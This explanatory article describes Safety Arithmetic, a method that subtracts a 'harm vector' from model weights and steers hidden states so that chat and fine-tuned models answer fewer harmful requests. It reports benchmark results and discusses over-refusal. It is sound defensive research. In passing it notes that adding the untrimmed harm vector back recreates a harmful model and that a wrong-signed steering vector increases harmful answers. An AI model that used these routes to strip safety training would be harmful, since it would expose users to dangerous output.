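# Safety Arithmetic: restoring the safety of language models by steering weights and activations

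## How Safety Arithmetic changes a model, step by step

Safety Arithmetic is a method for making a language model answer fewer harmful requests. The first stage, Harm Direction Removal, subtracts a set of numbers from the model's weights. The second, Safe-Align, adds another set of numbers to the model's internal states while the model is writing an answer. Hazra, Layek and colleagues introduced the method in a paper at EMNLP 2024, a major conference on natural language processing. They designed it for chat models as released, models later trained on a narrow task, and models edited to overwrite a single fact.

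### Weights, hidden states and task vectors

A language model computes its next word from two kinds of numbers, weights and hidden states. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every user and every question. Hidden states are temporary. As text passes through the model, each layer represents every token (a word or a piece of one) by a list of numbers, often several thousand long. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) defines the state at each layer as the state at the previous layer plus the outputs of the current layer's components. Since the model already builds its states by addition, adding another list from outside is an easy way to change them.

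After the initial training on web text, developers train a model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, list the usual methods as fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The result is an aligned chat model, whose refusals depend on the same weights as its other behavior, so later changes to the weights can damage them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) analyses how refusals collapse after fine-tuning on data with no harmful content. The explanations collected in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) include that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer and that it occupies only a sparse set of weights. Editing a model's weights to change single facts carries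 a similar risk. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) tested Meta's Llama 2 7B and found that a few dozen edits can be enough to compromise safety.

The tool that Safety Arithmetic borrows for repairing such damage is the task vector, from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Fine-tune a model on some task, then subtract the old weights from the new ones, entry by entry. Writing θ for a full set of weights, the task vector τ is

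τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

Adding τ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model. Subtracting τ from them gives a model that is worse at the task, which is useful when the task is unwanted. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic internet comments, which raised the toxic share of its output from 4.8% to 57%. When they subtracted a scaled version of the task vector from the original model, the share fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

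In the control experiments, a random vector of the same size changed nothing, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the weights. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments lowered the toxic share to 1.8%, a smaller reduction than subtraction achieved. Training the model directly to do badly on toxic text eliminated toxic output but ruined the model, raising its perplexity above ten billion.

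Ilharco and colleagues observed that the vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, and speculated that this keeps them from interfering, which would explain why subtracting one leaves other abilities alone. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, attribute the effect to weight disentanglement, which roughly means that moving the weights along one task's vector changes what the model does with that task's inputs and little else. They established this for models that handle images and text, and harmfulness may not separate as cleanly. Toxicity in GPT-2 is largely a matter of wording, whereas a harmful answer from a chat model draws on the same knowledge and the same habit of complying as a harmless one.

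### Harm Direction Removal

Harm Direction Removal treats answering harmful requests as a task and subtracts it, an idea that an earlier method, RESTA, also relied on. Hazra and colleagues take an aligned chat model and fine-tune a copy of it on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. The questions come from NicheHazardQA, a dataset of sensitive and unethical questions that first appeared in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (2024), the group's earlier study of what factual edits do to safety. Training on such pairs teaches the copy to comply. Subtracting the original chat model from the copy gives the harm vector:

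τ(harm) = θ(harmful copy) − θ(chat model)

This vector has one entry for every weight. Hazra and colleagues keep the 10% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. They multiply what remains by a number λ, between 2 and 3, and subtract it from the model they want to repair:

θ(repaired) = θ(target) − λ · τ(harm, trimmed)

The target can be the chat model itself or a model derived from it, such as a version fine-tuned on mathematics or one with an edited fact. Safety Arithmetic subtracts the harm vector from the target's weights entry by entry, so the target must have the same architecture as the model the vector came from. In edited models, a mask limits the subtraction to certain layers. The two models should also share a starting point, because a harm vector from one family of models has no obvious meaning in another. Ilharco and colleagues did all their arithmetic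 on models fine-tuned from the same initial weights.

For the trimming, the paper credits TIES-merging, a procedure that Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, developed for a different purpose. They wanted to combine several fine-tuned models into one, and found that simple averaging loses information in two ways. A weight that matters a great deal to one model gets diluted by small, irrelevant changes to the same weight in the others. And two models may need to move a weight in opposite directions, so that the changes cancel. Their procedure has three steps:

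1. Trim each task vector to its largest entries.
2. For every weight, choose a sign, plus or minus, according to which has the larger total across the trimmed vectors.
3. Average only those entries whose sign agrees with the choice.

Harm Direction Removal applies TIES to a single vector, so only the trimming step has any effect. Each entry already has the sign with the larger total, and the average over the entries that agree is an average over one number. "TIES" in descriptions of Safety Arithmetic therefore means only keeping the top tenth of the vector's entries. In *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024) also used one task vector, to restore language skills in a model trained on images. They trimmed the vector to its largest entries, scaled it and added it to the model.

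There is decent evidence that trimming a task vector preserves most of its effect. Across eleven tasks, Yadav and colleagues found that the largest 20% of entries performed about as well as the full vector, and they made 20% their default. Safety Arithmetic keeps only the largest 10%. This leaves nine tenths of the target's weights unchanged, which should limit the damage to its other abilities. But an entry's size is a poor guide to what it encodes. A copy fine-tuned on harmful answers also learns their length, tone and layout, and some of the largest entries may record those traits. The procedure does not separate these entries from the ones that encode harmfulness, so λ scales them all equally.

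A λ of 2 or 3 is large compared with the multiplier of 1 that the ready-made recipe of Yadav and colleagues uses to add its merged vector, but part of the increase makes up for the trimming. If the entries of the harm vector followed a bell curve, the largest tenth would hold about 44% of the vector's squared length, or two thirds of its length. The subtraction would then move the chat model about 1.3 times as far as the harmful fine-tuning moved the copy with λ at 2, and about twice as far with λ at 3. Real task vectors need not follow a bell curve, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that the repaired model ends up further from the original chat model than the harmful copy did, in the opposite direction, with weights that no training run has produced.

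### Safe-Align

Safe-Align changes the model's hidden states and leaves its weights unchanged. It is based on the in-context vector of Liu and colleagues (2023). In in-context learning, a language model picks up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. According to *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), Liu and colleagues run each example's input and target output through the model separately, join the hidden states from all the layers into one long list, and use principal component analysis to extract a single vector for the task. They add this vector to the hidden states for a new question to get the benefit of the examples without including them in every prompt.

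In Safe-Align the "task" is to answer safely. Hazra and colleagues take about 30 questions, again from NicheHazardQA, and give each of them a safe answer and a harmful one. They run both versions through the model and record the hidden state of the last token at every layer. The last token is the natural place to look, because in these models it is the only position whose state can reflect the entire text. Subtracting the harmful state from the safe state leaves one difference per question. The in-context safety vector is the first principal direction of these differences, meaning the direction along which they are largest overall. Writing v for the vector and d for a difference between a safe and a harmful state, the objective is to choose v so as to maximise

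the average over all questions of (v · d)²

where v · d is the dot product, which measures how far d extends along v.

As printed, this objective has no solution, because doubling v quadruples the result, so a longer vector always scores better. The formula needs the constraint that v has length 1, which is standard in principal component analysis and surely what the paper intends.

Because the dot product is squared, v and −v score the same, but only one of them points from harmful answers towards safe ones. Software chooses the sign by convention, and the conventions differ. *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (2026), a paper on statistical method, lists three: Stata makes the entries of the vector sum to a positive number, Matlab makes the largest entry positive, and R by default makes the first entry nonnegative. None of these conventions is related to safety, so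 anyone who reimplements Safe-Align has to check that the safe states lie further along v than the harmful ones do, and flip v if they don't, because the wrong sign would steer the model towards harmful answers.

The method uses a principal direction, although the plain average of the differences is simpler and has a definite sign. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) proved that the average difference is the best single vector to add if the aim is to bring each undesired state as close as possible to its desired partner, measured by squared distance. In their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the average also beat the principal direction on all seven behaviours they tested. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, steering with the average gave 90% accuracy and steering with the principal direction gave 64%. They explain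 that the direction in which the differences vary most may have little to do with what separates the good answers from the bad. This is a risk with thirty questions on thirty subjects, which will differ in many ways besides safety.

How far this criticism applies to Safe-Align depends on whether Safe-Align subtracts the average from the data before looking for a direction, as standard principal component analysis does. If all 30 differences were identical, subtracting the average would leave no variation and so no useful direction. Im and Li use this case as an illustration. Read literally, the objective above subtracts no average. With identical differences, it would recover exactly the right line, but not which way to move along it. When the differences mostly agree, it gives a direction close to that of the plain average. Im and Li also steered at a single layer and mostly scored multiple-choice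 answers, so their tests are a reason to try the average in Safe-Align but don't prove that the principal direction fails there.

With v in hand, Safe-Align changes every hidden state h, at every layer and for every token, in two moves. It adds α · v, with α set to 0.12. Then it rescales the sum so that the state keeps its old length:

h(new) = (h + α · v) × (length of h) / (length of h + α · v)

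The rescaling lets the push change a state's direction without making it longer. Later layers were trained on states within a certain range of sizes, and without the rescaling, repeating the push at every layer could move states well outside that range.

### A worked example

For example, a model might have two weights, 0.80 and 0.30. A copy fine-tuned on harmful answers has weights of 0.85 and 0.301, so the harm vector is (0.05, 0.001). Harm Direction Removal trims this vector by keeping the large entry and setting the small one to zero, then subtracts λ times the result from the original weights. With λ at 2, the first weight becomes 0.80 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.70, and the second stays at 0.30.

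Suppose the repaired model produces a hidden state of (3, 4), which has length 5, and the safety vector points along the first axis, v = (1, 0). Adding 0.12 · v gives (3.12, 4), which has a length of about 5.07. Scaling that back to length 5 gives about (3.08, 3.94). The state has moved towards the safe side on the first axis, but the rescaling has also slightly reduced its value on the second axis, which had nothing to do with safety.

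The state has now turned by about one degree in total. The effect of a value like 0.12 depends on the length of the state. If the state were ten times as long, the same addition would turn it by a tenth of a degree, and if its length were 1, by about five degrees. The effect of α therefore depends on the scale of a model's hidden states, and a value tuned on one model may be too weak or too strong for another. The turns also accumulate, because each layer starts from a state that the previous layer has already shifted.

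### What "training-free" and "test-time" mean here

Hazra and colleagues call Safety Arithmetic "training-free", and their subtitle calls it a framework for "test-time" alignment, where test time is when a finished model answers a user. Both terms need some qualification.

The target model's weights change by a single subtraction, with no examples and no optimisation. Producing the harm vector does require training, because it comes from an ordinary fine-tuning run on a copy of the chat model, using a set of harmful answers. But one harm vector can serve every model that descends from the same chat model, so a developer with ten fine-tuned versions needs one harmful fine-tuning run and ten subtractions, where conventional safety training would need ten runs. One drawback is that anyone who has the chat model and the untrimmed harm vector can add the two together to obtain the harmful copy.

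Only Safe-Align is a "test-time" method as Saglam and Kalogerias use the term. They apply it to methods that neither modify the target model nor learn additional parameters, including those that add vectors to hidden states. Harm Direction Removal doesn't qualify because it changes a tenth of the weights before the model receives any questions. The two stages can also be run separately. The code that Hazra and colleagues released has separate notebooks for Harm Direction Removal, with and without the trimming, and instructions for running the safety vector without Harm Direction Removal.

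Harm Direction Removal and Safe-Align also use resources at different times. Harm Direction Removal needs the fine-tuning run, and enough memory or disk space for a second set of weights. After that it adds no work, because the repaired model has the same size and runs at the same speed as before. Safe-Align needs little preparation, about 60 passes of a short text through the model, but it adds work for every token from then on. The extra arithmetic is tiny, since adding and rescaling a list of 4,096 numbers takes well under a thousandth of the operations that a layer of that width already performs. In practice the software has to interrupt the model at every layer, which takes more time than the arithmetic.

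*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured the slowdown from adding a vector at every layer and every token in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. Throughput fell by 12.3% for short answers and 6.5% for long ones when many requests ran together, and by 21% and 16% when requests ran one at a time. EasySteer is a software library built to add vectors to hidden states quickly. An older library, repeng, produced 34 tokens a second on short single requests, compared with 53 for EasySteer. Safe-Align's rescaling would add slightly to the slowdown. On larger models the relative slowdown should be smaller, because the computation inside a layer grows faster than the length of the vector.

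Harm Direction Removal has to read and change the model's weights, and Safe-Align has to run the model in software that exposes its hidden states. So only developers working on their own models and people using models with public weights can apply Safety Arithmetic.

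## Results on chat models: harmful answers, general ability and needless refusals

Hazra and colleagues tested Safety Arithmetic on two aligned chat models of about seven billion parameters each, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Llama 2 went through extensive safety training and tends to refuse too much, while Mistral's early instruction models were far more permissive. In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues gave the previous version of the Mistral model 200 unsafe prompts, and it complied fully with 64% of them.

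### The questions and the judge

The test used the whole of five existing sets of harmful questions:

- AdvBench has about 500 instructions on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and threats.
- HEx-PHI has 330 instructions in 11 categories. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took the categories from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses.
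- DangerousQA has about 200 toxic questions, which an older OpenAI model wrote.
- HarmfulQA has about 1,960 questions on ten subjects, from history to business.
- NicheHazardQA has about 388 questions on six subjects, including propaganda, cruelty and weapons technology.

The models received these questions directly, without any trick to get round their training, so "attack success rate" here means the share of plain requests that got a harmful answer. Each question came with an instruction to give only the answer. GPT-4 then gave an explanation and a label of "harmful" or "not harmful" for each answer. Its instructions described the question as harmful but did not define harm.

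### Harmful answers

These are the attack success rates on AdvBench and HEx-PHI, in percent:

| | Llama 2, AdvBench | Llama 2, HEx-PHI | Mistral, AdvBench | Mistral, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 19.81 | 42.42 | 60.96 | 54.55 |
| Harm Direction Removal alone | 12.88 | 24.85 | 39.81 | 40.00 |
| Safe-Align alone | 14.62 | 23.94 | 44.23 | 47.58 |
| Both stages | 6.15 | 11.82 | 24.23 | 35.15 |

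On the other three sets, Llama 2's rate fell from 8.5% to 4.5% (DangerousQA), from 24.0% to 6.8% (HarmfulQA) and from 31.6% to 5.7% (NicheHazardQA). Mistral's rate fell from 59.0% to 23.5% (DangerousQA), from 49.7% to 34.3% (HarmfulQA) and from 41.1% to 34.3% (NicheHazardQA). The treated Mistral model still did worse than untreated Llama 2 on four of the five sets.

Harm Direction Removal reduced harmful answers more than Safe-Align did on four of the five sets for each model. The two stages also seem to prevent different harmful answers. On AdvBench, one stage alone left 65% of Llama 2's harmful answers and the other left 74%. If their effects were independent, using both would lower the rate of harmful answers to about 9.5%, but the measured rate is 6.15%. For Mistral on HEx-PHI, the same calculation gives 34.9%, close to the measured 35.15%.

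The method worked least well on technical subjects. After treatment, Llama 2 still gave harmful answers to 17% of NicheHazardQA's questions on weapons technology, compared with no more than 6% on any other subject in that set. Mistral's rate on weapons technology fell only from 60% to 55%. Perhaps the method works partly on tone, which would make it less effective on technical answers, since these can be harmful in content but neutral in tone. This is a guess, but it fits the earlier worry about what the harm vector encodes.

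Hazra and colleagues also compared Safety Arithmetic with two methods that adjust next-token probabilities without changing the model's weights or hidden states. *SafeDecoding* (2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model on refusals and uses it to shift the first two tokens of each answer towards refusing. Self-CD, from Shi, Wang and colleagues' *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024), runs the model with and without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's question) that stresses safety, then subtracts some multiple of the difference. On Llama 2, SafeDecoding gave 8.21% on AdvBench and 19.8% on HEx-PHI, and Self-CD gave 9.56% and 22.78%. Safety Arithmetic did better than both on all five sets, though its lead over SafeDecoding was about two points or less on every set except HEx-PHI.

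This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Shi and colleagues built Self-CD to reduce needless refusals and claim only that it does almost no damage to safety. It might still lower the rate of harmful answers here, since a small enough subtraction leaves part of the safety prompt's effect in place. The AdvBench rates of 8.21% and 9.56% also don't correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 520, though all the other AdvBench rates do. The two methods' rates on DangerousQA and HEx-PHI likewise don't correspond to whole numbers out of 200 and 330. These figures may be averages over several runs, or come from different samples.

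On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, an attack that exploits access to the weights raised the treated Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 8.18% to 19.49%. The untreated model's rate under the same attack was 26.41%.

### Overlap between training and test questions

The harm vector came from fine-tuning on every question in NicheHazardQA, paired with harmful answers, and the safety vector used some of the same questions. NicheHazardQA is also one of the five test sets, so the other four are better evidence. Llama 2's rate on NicheHazardQA fell by 82%, its largest relative fall on any set, as one would expect if the overlap helped. But Mistral's rate fell by only 17%, its smallest relative fall, so the overlap doesn't guarantee a good result.

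As a check, Hazra and colleagues computed the safety vector from a similar number of examples in another dataset, MaliciousInstruct. Llama 2 then gave 37 harmful answers out of 520 on AdvBench (7.12%), compared with 32 in the main experiment, so the choice of examples for Safe-Align made little difference. The check doesn't address the overlap, because the harm vector still came from NicheHazardQA and AdvBench was never part of the training data.

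### Llama 2's starting score

A bigger problem is that the Safety Arithmetic paper reports much higher rates of harmful answers from untreated Llama 2 than another paper with a shared author, Poria. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) tested the same untreated model on three of the same question sets in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, the paper that introduced RESTA. They found harmful answers to 1.53% of questions from HarmfulQA, 1.51% from AdvBench and 1.51% from DangerousQA. The Safety Arithmetic paper reports 23.99%, 19.81% and 8.50%, respectively.

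The gap is even wider on HEx-PHI. Qi and colleagues found that untreated Llama 2 gave harmful answers to between 0% and 0.6% of the 330 prompts, or at most two, depending on the system prompt. *SafeDecoding* reports 2%, and *Safety Arithmetic* reports 42.42%, or 140 answers.

Sampling can't explain this difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues used 196 questions from HarmfulQA and a random 200 of AdvBench's 520. If 103 of the 520 drew harmful answers, a random 200 should include about 40 of them, but 1.51% corresponds to three. Both papers used all of DangerousQA, and the counts still differ, at about 3 and 17. Bhardwaj and colleagues also left out answers that GPT-4 declined to label, but probably very few for this model, because their percentages match three harmful answers in 196 or 199.

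The judges differed more. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 against a written usage policy, and counted only a 5 as harmful. This threshold is stricter than a yes-or-no verdict, but it explains little of the gap. In the run where they found a rate of 0.3%, the average grade was 1.06. With 330 answers and a minimum grade of 1, at most about 6% of the answers could have scored above 1. Counting all of those as harmful would still give a rate far below 42%.

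A badly instructed judge could produce a gap of this size. Röttger and colleagues labelled answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model by hand and found that, without a system prompt, it fully complied with none of their 200 unsafe prompts. GPT-4 classed 27% of the same answers as full compliance. They asked GPT-4 about refusal rather than harm, so the error may not apply directly to judgments of harm, but it is as large as most of the differences here.

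The other main possible cause is the instruction to give only the answer, since it rules out a refusal with an explanation. A general instruction to comply does not seem to be enough, because Qi and colleagues measured 0.3% with a system prompt that told the model always to carry out users' instructions. *SafeDecoding* used Llama 2's original safety prompt, which would have kept its rates low. Leaving out the special markers that Llama 2 expects around a user's message would also weaken its refusals. Running the untreated model with and without the extra instruction, and giving the answers to both kinds of judge, would show how much the instruction and the type of judge each contribute.

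Until someone does that, the gains for Llama 2 are hard to interpret. A model that starts at 1.5% on AdvBench can't fall by nearly 14 points, and the treated model's 6.15% is four times what Bhardwaj and colleagues measured without treatment. The comparisons within the Safety Arithmetic paper are still informative if every version of the model was tested with the same prompt and judge. They suggest that the method reduces the answers judged harmful in this set-up, but not that it makes Llama 2 safer as people ordinarily run it, where there may be very little room for improvement on direct questions.

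Mistral's results are more convincing on this point because its high starting rate agrees with what Röttger and colleagues found when they checked the earlier version by hand. Mistral would be the best choice for judging the method on a single chat model. Its relative reduction ranged from 17% to 60%.

### General ability

Hazra and colleagues measured general ability with four standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, Llama 2's score fell from 0.469 to 0.456 and Mistral's from 0.620 to 0.601. Llama 2 also lost about 0.015 on each of two other multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and ARC. These losses are small, but the claim of no degradation in the results caption is wrong. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so falls of this size are unlikely to be noise. Guessing alone would score 0.25 on MMLU, and the models lost 5% to 6% of their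 score above that level.

Harm Direction Removal alone gave nearly the same MMLU score as the full method, so most of the drop seems to come from changing the weights.

Llama 2's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular falsehood, rose from 0.451 to 0.615, by far the largest change on any of the four benchmarks. Mistral's score rose much less, from 0.666 to 0.697. The paper doesn't explain Llama 2's gain. The harmful answers used to build the harm vector may have included propaganda and conspiracy theories, and subtracting the vector may have made the model less willing to endorse falsehoods in general. A more cautious model might also prefer the more cautious option.

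Hazra and colleagues kept 10% of the harm vector as a compromise between safety and ability. They tried several percentages and found that MMLU scores fell significantly as they kept more of the vector. At 10%, the model retained its general performance and the attack success rate was low.

Subtracting the whole vector, without trimming, raised the attack success rate in nine of ten comparisons, by 0.4 to 3 points. The exception was Llama 2 on HEx-PHI, where the rate fell from 42.42% to 39.70%. The increases are strange because the whole vector contains every entry of the trimmed one, and subtracting an untrimmed vector had worked well against toxic text in GPT-2. All the rates stayed within about three points of the untreated model's, which looks more like the result of a subtraction with hardly any effect, such as a much smaller λ would give. The paper reports no separate λ for these runs.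 Subtracting two or three times the full effect of harmful fine-tuning may instead have damaged the weights that refusals and MMLU scores depend on, but a badly damaged model would probably give erratic rates. Trimming clearly did better in these runs, but it would take results at several values of λ to tell whether the small entries are actively harmful or the comparison used a poor setting.

None of these benchmarks tests long-form writing. A model can pick the right option on MMLU and still write worse prose or make things up. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested for such damage in *Beyond Multiple Choice* by adding vectors to the hidden states of thirteen models while they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. Quality was stable at low steering strengths. At high strengths, the models first invented facts that fit the steering direction, for example to make a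 summary more positive, and then began repeating words. Larger models degraded less, and a toxicity vector reduced quality at lower strengths than a sentiment vector did.

Braun and colleagues' steering strengths can't be converted to the α of 0.12 that Safe-Align uses, because they added the average difference between two kinds of text, only in the middle-to-late layers and without rescaling. Their study shows that the tests in the Safety Arithmetic paper could easily miss harm to free-form text, but not that Safe-Align causes such harm. *SafeDecoding* includes a test of free-form text, MT-Bench, which scores a model's written responses to varied instructions out of 10. The SafeDecoding defence lowered Llama 2's score from 6.38 to 6.07.

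### Needless refusals

A model can avoid harmful answers by refusing everything, so a safety method also needs to be tested for over-refusal. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

After Safety Arithmetic, Llama 2's refusal rate on the harmless prompts fell from 17.8% to 8.7%, and Mistral's went from 5.2% to 5.7%. These percentages match a total of 230 prompts, not 250, and the paper doesn't explain why. With 230 prompts, Llama 2's refusals fell from 41 to 20, a real difference, while Mistral's were effectively unchanged, going from 12 to 13. Among the chat models, only Llama 2's results support the abstract's claim that the method reduces over-refusal.

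Surprisingly, Llama 2 refuses fewer harmless requests and also answers fewer harmful ones. Methods of this kind usually improve one and worsen the other. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) argues that adding a fixed tendency to refuse, as SafeDecoding does, or subtracting one, as Self-CD does, cannot both reduce over-refusal and maintain safety. Safe-Align, too, applies the same adjustment to every request.

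The two rates can fall together if the model gets better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Over-refusal seems to come largely from reacting to single words, so there is room to improve. Shi and colleagues found that Llama 2 gives a word like "kill" about the same weight whether the question is dangerous or not, and that a safety prompt increases the effect. When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's original system prompt, full refusals of harmless prompts fell from 38% to 14%, and the model still did not fully comply with any of the unsafe prompts. But Safety Arithmetic does not teach the model to tell harmless requests from harmful ones, because both of its vectors come from harmful questions only, with no harmless questions that contain alarming words.

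A more likely explanation is that the treated model has moved towards a kind of answer that neither test counts against it. The safe answers used to build the safety vector need not be refusals, and might instead give general information or suggest something legal. A model that gives more answers like that would score better on both tests and would be an improvement for many uses.

Vague or irrelevant answers would have the same effect on the scores, though, without being an improvement. GPT-4 is unlikely to label such answers harmful, and Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt to answer as compliance, however inaccurate. The small loss on MMLU suggests that the treated model is not broken, but it is weak evidence about the quality of the model's written answers.

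The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. For the large Llama 2 model without a system prompt, Röttger and colleagues found 14% full and 15.6% partial refusals by hand. Searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" gave 26.8%, and classifying the responses with GPT-4 gave 12.4% full and 3.6% partial. If Safety Arithmetic changes how a model words its refusals, a search for stock phrases would find fewer of them even if the model declined just as often. There were only 41 refusals before treatment and 20 after, so someone could read them all in an afternoon, along with the new answers to prompts the model used to refuse.

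## Results on fine-tuned and edited models

Hazra and colleagues also tested Safety Arithmetic on fine-tuned and edited models. The fine-tuned models were WizardMath and LlamaMath, which specialise in mathematics, and EvolCodeAlpaca, which writes code. The tests used the same question sets and judge as before, and all three models gave harmful answers far more often than untreated Llama 2 did.

### Fine-tuned models

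| | AdvBench, untreated | AdvBench, both stages | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | 79.62% | 37.69% | 53% |
| LlamaMath | 56.73% | 15.58% | 73% |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 92.19% | 51.54% | 44% |

Even after these large reductions, EvolCodeAlpaca still answered more than half of the harmful requests, and WizardMath answered them at nearly twice the rate of untreated Llama 2.

Two of these three models, EvolCodeAlpaca and WizardMath, probably never had safety training for fine-tuning to erode, although erosion is the usual account of such models. Neural Magic and Cerebras made EvolCodeAlpaca from the pretrained version of Llama 2, not the chat version. WizardLM (2023) trained version 1.1 of WizardMath from Mistral-7B, which is also a pretrained model. The tests seem to have used that version, since WizardLM gives its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as 83.2%,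 and Hazra and colleagues measured 82.0%. LlamaMath probably did have safety training, because it appears to be the model Bhardwaj and colleagues made for their RESTA experiments by fine-tuning Llama 2's chat version on mathematics.

WizardMath and EvolCodeAlpaca had little safety to restore, unless their training data included some refusals. The method made these models safer than they had ever been, which is arguably more impressive than restoring lost safety. It may work because the harm vector represents the change in a chat model's weights when it unlearns its refusals. Subtracting that vector from a related model would then add some of the tendency to refuse, even if the related model never learned it. LlamaMath had the largest relative reduction, as one would expect if it did have refusals to recover, but the three models differ in too many other ways to show that this was the cause.

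WizardMath is based on Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, whose weights have different shapes from Llama 2's, so nobody can subtract a Llama harm vector from it. Its harm vector presumably came from the Mistral chat model, which is related to WizardMath only through Mistral's pretraining. If so, a harm vector can work on a model that shares only pretraining with the one that produced it, which would make the method more widely useful than the formula suggests.

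Math scores fell only slightly after Safety Arithmetic was applied. WizardMath's GSM8K score went from 0.820 to 0.810 and LlamaMath's from 0.256 to 0.247. On the standard test of 1,319 problems, each drop is about a dozen problems, which could be chance. GSM8K doesn't test whether EvolCodeAlpaca can still write working code.

Subtracting the whole harm vector, without trimming, lowered every attack success rate on the fine-tuned models, though it had raised nine of ten on the chat models. The untrimmed subtraction may have been weak in both cases, with a noticeable benefit only in models that gave many harmful answers to begin with. The settings may also have differed. In the code that Hazra and colleagues released, one notebook runs the trimmed subtraction for both chat and fine-tuned models, but the untrimmed subtraction has a separate notebook for each. The result on the fine-tuned models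 does at least count against the idea that the small entries of the harm vector are harmful in themselves.

On WizardMath, Safe-Align alone left the AdvBench rate unchanged and raised three of the other four rates. It helped when added after Harm Direction Removal had changed the weights.

The simplest explanation is that a small shift in the hidden states rarely changes the answer unless the model is already close to refusing. The first stage may bring WizardMath that close, while the untreated model may be too strongly disposed to comply. This would explain the unchanged rate on AdvBench, but not the rates that rose, unless those increases were noise. Another possible explanation is that WizardMath lacks safety training. In a model never trained to refuse, the safety vector may reflect only the topics of the safe and harmful texts, so shifting the hidden states along it would have no particular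 effect on compliance.

A third possible explanation is that the software gave the vector the wrong sign. Safe-Align would then increase harmful answers, as it did on three sets. If Hazra and colleagues recomputed the vector after changing the weights, the new vector could have had the right sign. This explanation would be the easiest to check. Running Safe-Align at a range of strengths, and with the average difference in place of the principal direction, would help distinguish between the other two.

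### Why lost refusals can come back

Two later studies of models that did have safety training suggest that fine-tuning preserves much of what a model needs to refuse requests. This may help explain why such crude arithmetic can restore refusals.

*When Safety Routing Breaks*, from September 2026, tested three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the released model, one with extra safety training on 256 examples, and one with extra safety training on about 10,000. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of each version on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a standard instruction dataset, and measured the attack success rate on HEx-PHI before and after. For Llama, the rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in the released version, from 0% to 85.7% with 256 safety examples, and from 0% to 59.6% with about 10,000. Qwen's rates rose to between 64% and 72%.

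Training on ten safety examples then brought the rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless samples, 50 safety examples were enough. Ten examples can hardly teach a model to recognise harm across 11 categories, so the model must already have been able to recognise most of it. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

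Some of the other evidence for this is weaker. Making the damaged model start its answer with "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. But those words tend to lead into a refusal in any model trained on enough English, with or without safety training. Copying the final layer's hidden state from the intact model into the damaged one at the first word of the answer restored 96.9% of the intact model's preference for refusing. That result is nearly guaranteed, because a model computes its next word directly from that state.

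The fine-tuning also damaged the released Llama model's general abilities. Its MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 with 100 samples and to 28.0, barely above guessing, with 5,000. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, the same model had an attack success rate of 2.4% and an MMLU score of 68.2 after 100 samples. The collapse after 100 harmless samples therefore depends heavily on the training method. The recovery experiments also don't test for needless refusals, which training on refusals could increase.

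In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for what fine-tuning leaves unchanged. They fine-tuned models with LoRA on Dolly, 15,000 instructions with human-written answers. For each text in a test set, they correlated the model's loss before fine-tuning with its loss afterward, where loss measures how badly a model predicts the text. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the correlation was 0.992 on HEx-PHI, 0.056 on Dolly and −0.055 on Alpaca. Across six models, the correlations on HEx-PHI ranged from 0.77 to 0.995, and none on the other two sets exceeded 0.55.

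Bach and colleagues also compared the loss landscape of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after fine-tuning. To map it, they shifted the weights in two directions over a grid of 20 by 20 points and plotted the loss on 32 texts at each point. Fine-tuning changed the curvature of this surface by 1.46% for harmful content and by 20.37% for general data. The researchers infer that the safety behaviour remains in a less influential part of the weights.

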